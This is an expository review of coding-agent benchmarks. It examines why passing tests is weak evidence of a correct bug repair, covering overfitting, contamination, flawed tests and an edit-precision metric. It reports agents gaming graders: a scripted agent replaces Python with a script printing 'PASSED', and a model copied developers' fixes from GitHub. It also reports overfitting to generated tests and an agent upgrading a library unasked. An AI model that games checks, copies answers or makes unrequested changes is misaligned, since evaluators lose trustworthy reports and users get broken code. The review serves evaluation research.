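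Frontier models show the same pattern on longer tasks. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models in *Multi-step SWE* on 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, and counted a run as successful only if every step passed. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of runs. The formula predicts at least one success in four runs on 56% of the projects, but the model achieved this on 31.9%. Most of the tasks involved building or upgrading software rather than repairing it.

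In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. It may still be able to solve some of them, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task in each run has a 43% chance of failing all eight times.

Repeated attempts raise g in the pass-rate model without improving diagnosis. If g rose from 0.10 to 0.28, as it did for Jha's fresh attempts, a 76% pass rate would imply a d of 0.72 instead of 0.78. The 0.28 figure probably understates g for planted faults, because Jha's models had already failed every problem once. It also overstates what an agent could achieve in practice on Jha's problems, because Jha counted a program as repaired if any of the 16 solutions passed the hidden tests, whereas an agent has to choose one solution to submit without seeing those tests.

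### When a targeted repair beats starting again

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents divide up a task. The researchers collected 536 failed runs on web tasks, such as finding a fact or changing a setting on a website. For a targeted repair, their software replayed the recorded run up to a step that looked suspicious, gave the system an instruction based on what seemed wrong, and let it continue. All the methods used the same model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

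| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to a suspicious step, with an instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
| Run again from the start | 3 | 6.90% |
| Run again after the system reviews its own answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Run again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The random step serves the same purpose as Jha's random gap, and it shows that replaying part of a run is not enough by itself. The successful method also chose the step better and added an instruction, but Luan and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

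Several differences could explain why targeted repair did better than a new attempt here but worse in Jha's experiment. The system could redo everything after the suspicious step, whereas Jha's models had to fit a replacement into an otherwise unchanged program. The system also received some account of what had gone wrong. Luan and colleagues set the model's randomness to the minimum, which probably made the reruns less varied than Jha's fresh attempts. The reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time.

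The tasks also differed. The description of a programming exercise contains everything needed to write the answer, but a web question requires information that the system has to find, and starting again does not supply it. In one task, the system had to calculate how often Chicago had snow on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages it retrieved did not contain the data. In one rerun, the system answered 30% and said it was relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer because the number was right.

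That rerun passed without correcting the original failure, much as a rewritten function can pass without a diagnosis. Successful runs could also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

To rewrite code well, an agent needs to know what the code should do, and in a large project some of that information may exist only in the code. The original profit function gives an error for an empty list. Suppose the summary page catches that error and displays "no prices yet". The rewritten function returns 0 instead, so the page would report a profit of zero. The agent couldn't learn this from the function's name or the user's bug report. It would have to read the old function and the code that calls it.

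*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, calls a requirement explicit if the task prompt states it and implicit if not. Bug reports leave many requirements implicit. Zeng and colleagues point out that when OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified, its reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks they sampled for underspecified problem statements.

An agent can recover some of the missing requirements from the project. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asks agents to find and fix bugs without a bug report, so it relies on other evidence of the right behaviour. It accepts the project's documentation, the descriptions and type annotations inside its code, other code in the same project, and outside standards that the project says it follows. It also accepts failures that are wrong in any program, such as an infinite loop or the accidental deletion of a user's data. To rewrite a function safely, an agent would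 have to consult many of the same sources.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old business system to new technology. The agent carried over rules that the code stated directly, such as checks on input, but lost some that were less visible. One was an optional setting that removed energy from a list of consumption types. Another prevented users from deleting certain codes. This rule was not obvious from the source code alone because the program loaded one of those codes from a database when it started.

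Stronger models make similar mistakes. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, and the new version sent two kinds of web request to the wrong place. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, which was the best available description of what the new program should do. It noticed the difference and reversed the change.

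The extreme case is rebuilding a whole program without its source code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, gave agents 200 working programs with their documentation. The agents could run each program but not read its code, so they had to discover its behaviour by trying different inputs. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 reproduced any program completely, and the best passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. Stronger models have come out since, and few repairs involve rewriting anything so large. But these agents had a correct program to consult, whereas an agent repairing a bug has an old version that is wrong in some unknown way.

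g should therefore be lower in a large repository than on a programming exercise, so a pass on a repository task is better evidence of a diagnosis, unless the agent has memorised the developer's fix. The difference depends on how much behaviour is undocumented, not just on the project's size. A well-documented function with few callers may be as easy to rewrite as an exercise, even in a large repository.

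An agent can also break behaviour that no test checks and still pass. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of how language models repair bugs introduced by earlier changes, includes an example from a program that decodes messages from tracking devices. The developer fixed the bug with one check that enough data remained before the program read a status code. The model added six checks across the method, and one of them could make the program skip the time stamp in an incomplete message. The program would then read part of the time stamp as the status code and record the wrong result. No test included such a message, so the patch passed.

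## What a passing test suite fails to check

Even before language models, repair systems produced patches that passed the tests but broke something else. GenProg, an early repair system, generated many variants of a faulty program and used test results to guide its search. The tests were its only information about what the program should do. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches that such systems had produced. Most of those that passed the tests were equivalent to a single change that deleted the functionality involved, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu's *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025).

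If the tests were weak enough, deleting code would also "repair" the profit function. Suppose the only tests are the falling list of prices 9, 6, 1 and the single price 5, both of which should return 0. Deleting the faulty line makes the function return 0 for every list, so it passes both tests without calculating a profit.

A plausible patch is correct only if it makes the program behave as intended on every valid input. A patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the repair but fails others that check the same requirements. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting in 2015 by repairing small programs with one set of tests and grading them with a second, independently written set. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that better repair tests led to better results on the second set. But novice programmers' patches also overfitted,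 and reducing patches to their smallest working form did not eliminate the problem, so a small patch may still be incorrect.

### What has changed since GenProg

Coding agents tend to keep code that the developer deleted, which is the opposite of the early systems' error. On SWE-bench, they also cannot see the grading tests, so they cannot keep editing until those tests pass.

Coding agents can overfit to generated tests even when the benchmark's own tests are hidden. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), a model repaired bugs using tests that another system had generated from the bug reports. Wu and colleagues give the counts for 449 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests, 251 passed them, but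 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revisions therefore led to 22 more patches passing the generated tests, but only eight more passing both sets. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and nine.

Flawed grading software is another old problem that has returned. In some of the experiments that Qi and colleagues re-examined, the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was part of the software that graded it. The original SWE-bench Pro had a similar weakness because it ran the grading tests in the environment where the agent had just been working. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted agent that edits no source code, replaces the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and gets full marks. The revised benchmark applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project before testing it.

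### Comparing patches on untested inputs

SWE-bench's grading software runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu took 877 passing patches that three systems had written for SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's tests on them. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something the developer's patch did not.

Existing tests can only reveal differences that someone thought to check. The researchers therefore built PatchDiff to search for inputs that make the agent's patch and the developer's patch behave differently. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and prompts it to write tests that only one of the patches passes. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

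PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the existing tests. A difference is not necessarily an error, because the bug report may allow both behaviours. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. Of the incorrect patches, 11 fixed the reported failure but broke unrelated behaviour, and six fixed only some of the cases covered by the report.

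One of the incorrect patches shows how an agent can remove a failure without diagnosing it. When automatic evaluation was switched off in SymPy, creating a point with real coordinates caused an error about imaginary ones, because the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returned something that Python treats as true. The developer fixed this by checking whether the imaginary part was zero. The agent, CodeStory, instead skipped the whole check whenever evaluation was off. Its patch removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test covered that case, which was missing from the benchmark's tests.

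From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were incorrect, which raised the systems' pass rates by an average of 6.4 points. The true share may be higher, because the estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong. The figure also may not apply to newer patches, because the three systems solved only 53% to 62% of the tasks, well below current agents.

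Unneeded changes caused some of these errors. In 21 of the 77 sampled cases, the difference came from something extra in the agent's patch, and in only four from something missing. Wang, Pradel and Liu attribute eight of the 22 incorrect patches to faulty extra changes. Better tests can catch such over-editing because the extra code changes what the program does.

### What maintainers and reviewers reject

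Maintainers judge more than how a project's code behaves. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, as in a normal review, but they could not run the project's automatic checks and did not require new tests.

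The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original developers' patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all years earlier. METR treated this as the baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

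The maintainers rejected half of the patches, but only some of those left the bug in place. Others broke different code, and many were rejected for code quality, which includes verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Unlike a test, a maintainer can reject a working patch because it rewrites too much. The models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

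Maintainers' opinions vary, as the 68% baseline suggests. Tests are more consistent, and *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned some reviewers' requirements into tests. The researchers took requirements from real code reviews, found places in other projects where the same requirements made sense, and planted a fault at each one. This produced 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. In one task, the program silently accepts an unsupported data type when it should raise an error. As an additional constraint, the error message must name the type. A patch that raises an error with a vague message repairs the fault but breaks the constraint.

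He and colleagues gave the agent both the bug report and the constraint, and tested each requirement separately:

| Model | Successful repairs that broke the constraint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67 of 227 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67 of 187 | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72 of 202 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 of 28 | 53.6% |
| All four models | 221 of 644 | 34.3% |

The agents had read the constraints, so missing information does not explain these failures. Leaving the constraint out lowered the share of GPT-5.5's repairs that satisfied it from 70.5% to 54.6%. He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could break the constraint, so the 34.3% figure is not an estimate for ordinary bugs.

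The constraints that agents broke most often included those requiring a repair to cover more than the reported case. The three stronger models met these constraints in only 46% to 63% of their successful repairs. An edit can therefore fail a review for being too narrow as well as for being too broad.

### Passing from memory

An agent may also pass because its model's training data included the benchmark tasks or their solutions, which is called contamination. This can happen with SWE-bench because the developers' fixes are on the internet along with the code.

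In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

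OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns and look for details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix, including the new condition, from a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code and the line it was on from only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from code that the developer had removed. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed the ones it published by hand.

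These examples prove that the models had memorised some fixes, but not how many passing patches depended on memory, because a model that can recite a fix might also be able to work it out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) instead tests whether a model can name the faulty file from the bug report alone. A correct answer suggests memory if the report gives no clue to the file's location.

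An agent with internet access can look up the fix without having memorised it. While preparing the new version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 passes, about a third, had evidently depended on the copied solutions.

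Wu and colleagues point out that contamination and weak tests are separate problems. A new task can have poor tests, and a model can pass an excellent test suite with a fix it has memorised. An evaluation therefore needs both good tests and tasks that the model has not seen.

### Correct patches that fail

A test can also reject a correct repair. *TestJack* describes an ideal in which the tests check a subset of what the task requires, while the developer's patch meets every requirement and includes some incidental choices. If a test checks one of those choices, an agent that satisfies the bug report but chooses differently will fail.

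OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that it found many such tests. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. One task was to show Python type hints in diagrams, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer invented for the fix. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before any test ran.

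The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had already had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not look for flaws in the 362 tasks outside that group.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to select 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer examination. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate includes tasks whose tests were too weak, which made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'.

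Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks, so if 30% were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would make some of these easy to pass. On others, an agent may have guessed an unstated detail, inferred it from the project or recalled it from training data. A pass on a task with unstated requirements can therefore be a sign of contamination, and failing such a task is poor evidence that the repair was bad.

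In October 2026, Dan and colleagues published their own audit of the 731 tasks. They counted 141 whose tests depended on behaviour, names or files that the instructions did not mention. They repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding the missing detail to the instructions, and dropped the rest. They counted another 34 whose tests were too weak. In one, the tests for a new cache checked only what happened after an error, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. Altogether they repaired or dropped 480 tasks, but more than half of these had problems with the grading software or its environment. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. Newer benchmarks try to exclude flawed tasks from the start. *SWE-sweep*, for example, rejected a task from the machine-learning project MLflow because its tests required a helper function called `_r_quote`.

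Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many benchmark tasks have tests that would reject a correct patch. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable repair would fail. Among tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

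Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements in the tests. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported bug, and 61% passed. Some of these patches must be wrong, since weaker tests also let through more incorrect patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their result as an upper limit. At that limit, each leading system would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks.

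METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample is small, and the maintainers' standard was stricter because they could reject a patch that fixed the bug but was badly written. Together, the audits are strong evidence that the tests reject some correct repairs, but the number is uncertain.

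### What more tests can expose

A passing patch can be an incomplete fix, an answer fitted to the tests, a remembered fix, or a correct but unneeded rewrite. The profit function provides an example of each:

| What the pass hides | Example | Can more tests expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | Subtracts the lowest price if it is positive, but otherwise still adds it | Yes, with a list that includes a negative price |
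| Answer fitted to the tests | Looks up stored answers | Yes, with almost any new list |
| Remembered fix | Changes the plus to a minus because the model has seen this exact fix | No |
| Correct but unneeded rewrite | Adds up day-to-day price changes, with the old error for empty lists restored | No |

By adding tests, researchers have had some success in catching incomplete patches and patches fitted to the existing tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add test cases to SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened test suite from a later project, SWE-ABS, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Before that, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on particular choices in the developer's patch. Adding tests cannot make a failing patch pass, so correct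 patches that already fail will still fail, and the new tests may reject other correct patches.

A fix that a model has memorised from its training data is often the developer's own patch, so it is correct, small and in the right place. Neither better tests nor measuring the size of the edit will show that it was memorised. Researchers instead have to use tasks newer than the training data or change the code so that the memorised fix no longer fits.

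Tests cannot detect that a repair rewrote more code than it needed to. If two programs give the same result for every input, they get the same grade on every possible test, no matter how much their code differs.

A test with an empty list would catch the first version of the rewritten profit function, but the agent could add one line to restore the old error for that input, and the rewrite would then pass every test that the one-character fix passes. Stronger tests can make a careless rewrite more likely to fail, especially in a large project with a lot of undocumented behaviour. They cannot distinguish a careful rewrite from a targeted edit, because the two differ only in how much of the old code the agent replaced.

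## Scoring the edit on programs with known faults

To measure how much working code a repair replaced, a researcher has to know which lines were faulty. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (April 2026, since revised) therefore starts from correct programs. The researchers planted faults in them, asked language models to repair the programs, and compared each model's edits with the edits that would undo the faults.

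### Planting the faults

The programs come from two collections of Python tasks. BigCodeBench tasks mostly test whether a program uses software libraries correctly, and LiveCodeBench tasks are algorithm problems from programming contests. For each correct program, the researchers randomly chose a kind of fault, a set of lines where it could go, and whether to add, delete or change one line. One of three language models (GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) then made the change. The researchers generated 20 changes per program and kept the ones that made the tests fail.

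An automatic tool that swaps operators would have been simpler, but its faults were too easy to repair. In an early pilot, frontier models scored at least 90% on both pass rate and precision with faults of this kind, such as the plus sign in the profit function. Language models could plant subtler mistakes, such as a default argument that keeps its contents from one call to the next.

The researchers then combined up to four faults in one program, placing them at least three lines apart so that correcting one would rarely affect another. This gave them 7,591 faulty programs. Nine models tried to repair every program, and the researchers dropped the 1,840 that at least seven models had repaired perfectly. The main results cover the other 5,751, which are harder on average than the full set. On the full set, each model's precision was 6 to 11 points higher, and the models ranked in the same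 order.

Each model received the task description, the faulty program and instructions to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, leave correct lines alone and not write a new solution. The model had one attempt and saw no tests, so it could not keep trying changes until something passed. A model that corrects one line out of thirty under these conditions and changes nothing else has almost certainly found the fault.

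### Matching edits to faults

Suppose the profit function has two faults:

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    lowest = 0                             # should be prices[0]
    best = 0
    for price in prices[1:]:
        best = max(best, price + lowest)   # should subtract
        lowest = min(lowest, price)
    return best
```

For the prices 4, 2, 7 and 3, this version returns 7 instead of 5. Correcting only the starting value makes it return 9, and correcting only the sign leaves the answer at 7, so the tests fail until both lines are right.

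The model returns a complete program. The scoring software compares it with the faulty one to find every line that the model added, deleted or changed, and then works in three steps:

1. It groups neighbouring edited lines into blocks.
2. It pairs the blocks with the planted faults. It looks first for blocks that are identical to a known correction. It pairs any other block with a fault if the block covers the faulty line, sits among the same surrounding lines, or makes the same edit somewhere else.
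3. For each pair that is not an exact match, it takes the faulty program, applies the model's block, corrects all the other faults with the known corrections, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the model has fixed that fault.

Because the software corrects the other faults before testing, a model can get credit for one good repair even if it missed three other faults and the program as a whole still fails. The two scores are:

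bug recall = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ) / k

edit precision = (F₁·|E₁| + F₂·|E₂| + … + Fₖ·|Eₖ|) / |Ê|

Here k is the number of planted faults, and Fᵢ is 1 if the model fixed fault i and 0 if it did not. |Eᵢ| is the number of lines in the known correction of fault i, and |Ê| is the number of lines the model edited anywhere in the program.

Suppose a model corrects both faults in the profit function and also adds some checks:

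```python
def best_profit(prices):
    if prices is None:                        # added
        raise ValueError("no prices given")   # added
    if len(prices) < 2:                       # added
        return 0                              # added
    lowest = prices[0]                        # corrected
    best = 0
    for price in prices[1:]:
        best = max(best, price - lowest)      # corrected
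        lowest = min(lowest, price)
    if best < 0:                              # added
        best = 0                              # added
    return best
```

The model edited eight lines, but the repair needed only two. The last check can never have any effect, because `best` starts at 0 and only goes up. If another model changes only the plus to a minus, the program still fails because of the wrong starting value, but the tests pass when the software corrects that value.

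| Patch | Lines edited | Edit precision | Bug recall | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects both faults and adds six lines of checks | 8 | 2/8 = 25% | 2/2 = 100% | pass |
| Corrects only the sign | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | fail |

A strict line count would penalise some sensible repairs. A programmer might replace the faulty line in the loop with these three:

```python
        profit = price - lowest
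        if profit > best:
            best = profit
```

This repair needs all three lines, but the known correction has only one, so the formula would give it a precision of 1/3. The researchers therefore added a tolerance, written ε, and replaced |Eᵢ| in the precision formula with:

credit for fault i = min(nᵢ, |Eᵢ| + ε)

Here, nᵢ is the smallest number of consecutive lines from the model's block that still fix the fault. For one-line faults the researchers set ε to 2, so a repair can get credit for up to three lines, and the three-line version scores 100%. The six lines of checks in the earlier patch still get no credit, because the corrected lines work without them.

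The tolerance also makes rewrites of short functions look better than they are. When a rewrite works only as a whole, the software credits up to three lines for each one-line fault the rewrite covers. A 30-line rewrite of a program with one fault can score at most 10%, but a five-line rewrite could score 60%.

### Similar pass rates, different edits

To get the results on the 5,751 programs, the researchers averaged the scores separately for programs with one, two, three and four faults, then averaged those four figures.

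| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 64.8% | 56.6% | 72.7% |
| Grok Code Fast | 58.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0% | 51.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
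| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but Claude's precision was 32 points higher. A benchmark that reported only pass rates would have shown no meaningful difference between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking had the highest pass rate but the second-lowest precision.

Across the nine models in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the correlation between pass rate and precision is almost exactly zero, so a model's pass rate does not predict how precise its edits were. The paper reports a "negative correlation", which might suggest that models pass more often by rewriting more, but its table does not show one.

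The researchers' claim is instead about how the scores change as a program contains more faults, and even that account is inconsistent. They say that pass rates fall as the number of faults rises and that precision shows the opposite trend, which would mean that it rises. But they also say that additional faults lower precision, in which case the two scores would be positively correlated. A rise in precision would be easy to explain for a model that rewrites whole functions, because more of the lines it replaces are faulty when a function has four faults.

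The gap between GPT-5.1-Codex and the other two fault-planting models also appeared on programs from PDB-Multi and DebugBench. PDB-Multi contains 256 longer programs, each with one to three faulty blocks of two to four lines. The researchers took 40 programs from DebugBench, another team's debugging benchmark.

| Programs | GPT-5.1-Codex, pass rate / precision | Claude Sonnet 4.5, pass rate / precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, pass rate / precision |
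|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-Multi | 77.0% / 27.9% | 64.8% / 65.9% | 72.7% / 57.8% |
| DebugBench sample | 90.0% / 61.9% | 87.5% / 78.4% | 85.0% / 79.4% |

The researchers also tested whether the planted faults look realistic. They mixed 100 of their programs with 100 from DebugBench, which they describe as synthetic, and asked experienced Python programmers which bugs had occurred naturally. The programmers were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Because DebugBench's bugs are also artificial, the result shows only that the planted faults resemble other artificial ones.

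The revised benchmark adds PDB-Wild, a set of multi-line faults in repository-scale code, and tests newer models on it. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while GPT-5.1-Codex had a pass rate of 68.6% and a precision of 37.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of about 78%. Models with higher pass rates tended to be more precise, with a correlation of about 0.6 across eight models. Claude Opus 4.7 planted the faults it was later asked to repair, which may have helped it.

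Developers have since replaced these models too. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested successors such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 on patches to whole repositories, using a different measure called necessity precision.

### What the prompt asks for

All the main results come from prompts that asked for minimal edits. On 500 of the BigCodeBench programs, the researchers also tried a free-form prompt that asked the model to debug the code without limiting the changes. Precision fell sharply for every model they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B ended up below 60%.

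The researchers conclude that Gemini's precision came mostly from following instructions and not from any inherent awareness of how much to edit. That is probably right, but the precision is also evidence that Gemini could find the faults, because an instruction to make small edits does not specify where they are. Its larger edits under the free-form prompt therefore probably did not come from an inability to find the faulty lines.

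Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, ran a similar comparison with 400 BigCodeBench functions, which averaged about ten lines. They planted one or two small faults in each function by fixed rules, such as swapping an operator or shifting an index by one. In one example, the fix required changing one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types and handled missing values, and it passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

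Their measure counts tokens, which are the names, operators and punctuation marks in the code:

excess edit size = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the faulty function, M is the model's version and G is the correct original. The distance d is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In a function of 100 tokens, a fix that replaces one token has a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces 20 tokens instead, the distance is 0.20 and the excess edit size is 0.19.

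Zhu and colleagues used two prompts. The first asked the model to fix and complete the function, and the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Over 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the added clause reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 points. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 combinations.

The higher pass rate suggests that an inability to find the faults was not why the models rewrote code. If it had been, a request to keep the code should have made them fail more often. The clause did not stop over-editing altogether. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting had an excess of 0.299 without the clause and 0.159 with it.

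More reasoning had no consistent effect. With the ordinary prompt, most models made slightly smaller edits when they reasoned first, but Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger ones. With the added clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to the original code when they reasoned, but DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further from it.

### More attempts and test feedback

A coding agent usually gets more than one attempt. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* allowed models up to three revisions on 500 programs, with their earlier failures included in the prompt. A second version allowed up to three attempts and also gave the models the tests and error messages. The process stopped as soon as a program passed.

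Both versions raised pass rates and bug recall. Precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when the models revised with test feedback than without it. Claude Code was the most precise of the systems with feedback, at about 50%.

The researchers suggest that models respond to a failed test with another broad rewrite instead of using it to locate the fault. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. If the process stops as soon as the tests pass, nothing prompts the model to go back and shrink its edit. Unneeded changes from a first attempt can also carry over into later ones, because models often stay close to their previous answer, as the small models did in Verma's retry experiment.

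When the models were given the tests and another attempt, they repaired more programs but did not edit more selectively. This weakens one possible defence of low precision, that a model rewrites code only because it has a single attempt and cannot check its work.

### What the extra edits were

The researchers interpret low precision as a sign that models regenerate solutions instead of debugging. Their manual review supports a milder conclusion. They inspected 240 patches that had either passed with an imperfect score or failed despite some correct edits. Among the passing patches that fixed every planted fault but had imperfect precision, they found the following:

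| What the patch did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed other code that was already correct | 66.8% |
| Fixed the fault correctly but with more edits than necessary | 13.7% |
| Added redundant checks | 9.8% |
| Rewrote the whole function | 7.8% |
| Also fixed a real bug in the original solution | 1.9% |

In the largest group, the patch included the necessary fix but also renamed variables, reordered statements or changed unrelated code. The model may have found the fault and then tidied the code around it, or it may have rewritten half the function on a vague suspicion and happened to replace the faulty line. The review does not separate these cases, but it does show that complete rewrites were uncommon in this group.

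Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify a larger number of edits. Of the 8,195 passing repairs produced by five frontier models, about a third changed no more of the function than the known correction did. Only 530, or 6.5%, had an excess edit size of at least 0.5. In 63.2% of those 530, the model had solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing code. In 64.2% it had added broad checks or fallbacks, and many repairs did both. Regeneration was therefore common only among the most heavily edited repairs.

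### Correct repairs with low scores

The 7.8% figure leaves out rewrites that the scoring software could not match to the planted faults. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that 16.5% of passing patches had a bug recall below 100%. In 70% of these, the model had restructured the code so much that the software missed the repair. In another 20%, the model had chosen a different minimal fix, and in the remaining 10%, the planted faults had affected each other.

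Even if every restructured repair were a regeneration, restructured repairs and complete rewrites would together make up at most about 18% of passing patches. This estimate comes from a small sample across several models, and the share could be much higher for a model such as GPT-5.1-Codex.

The main results show the same weakness in the recall measure. If a program passes its tests, none of the planted faults is still causing a failure, so its recall should be 100%. A model's average recall should therefore never be lower than its pass rate, but it was lower for GPT-5.1-Codex and both DeepSeek models, by 7.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking. The software also gives no precision credit for an unmatched repair, so these models' precision scores are probably somewhat too low.

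The scoring software can fail to recognise even a small repair. For example, storing the lowest price as a negative number repairs the original profit function by changing two separate lines, neither of which is the faulty one. Neither change works alone, and the software tests separate blocks one at a time, so it would give this repair 0% for both precision and recall even though the program passes.

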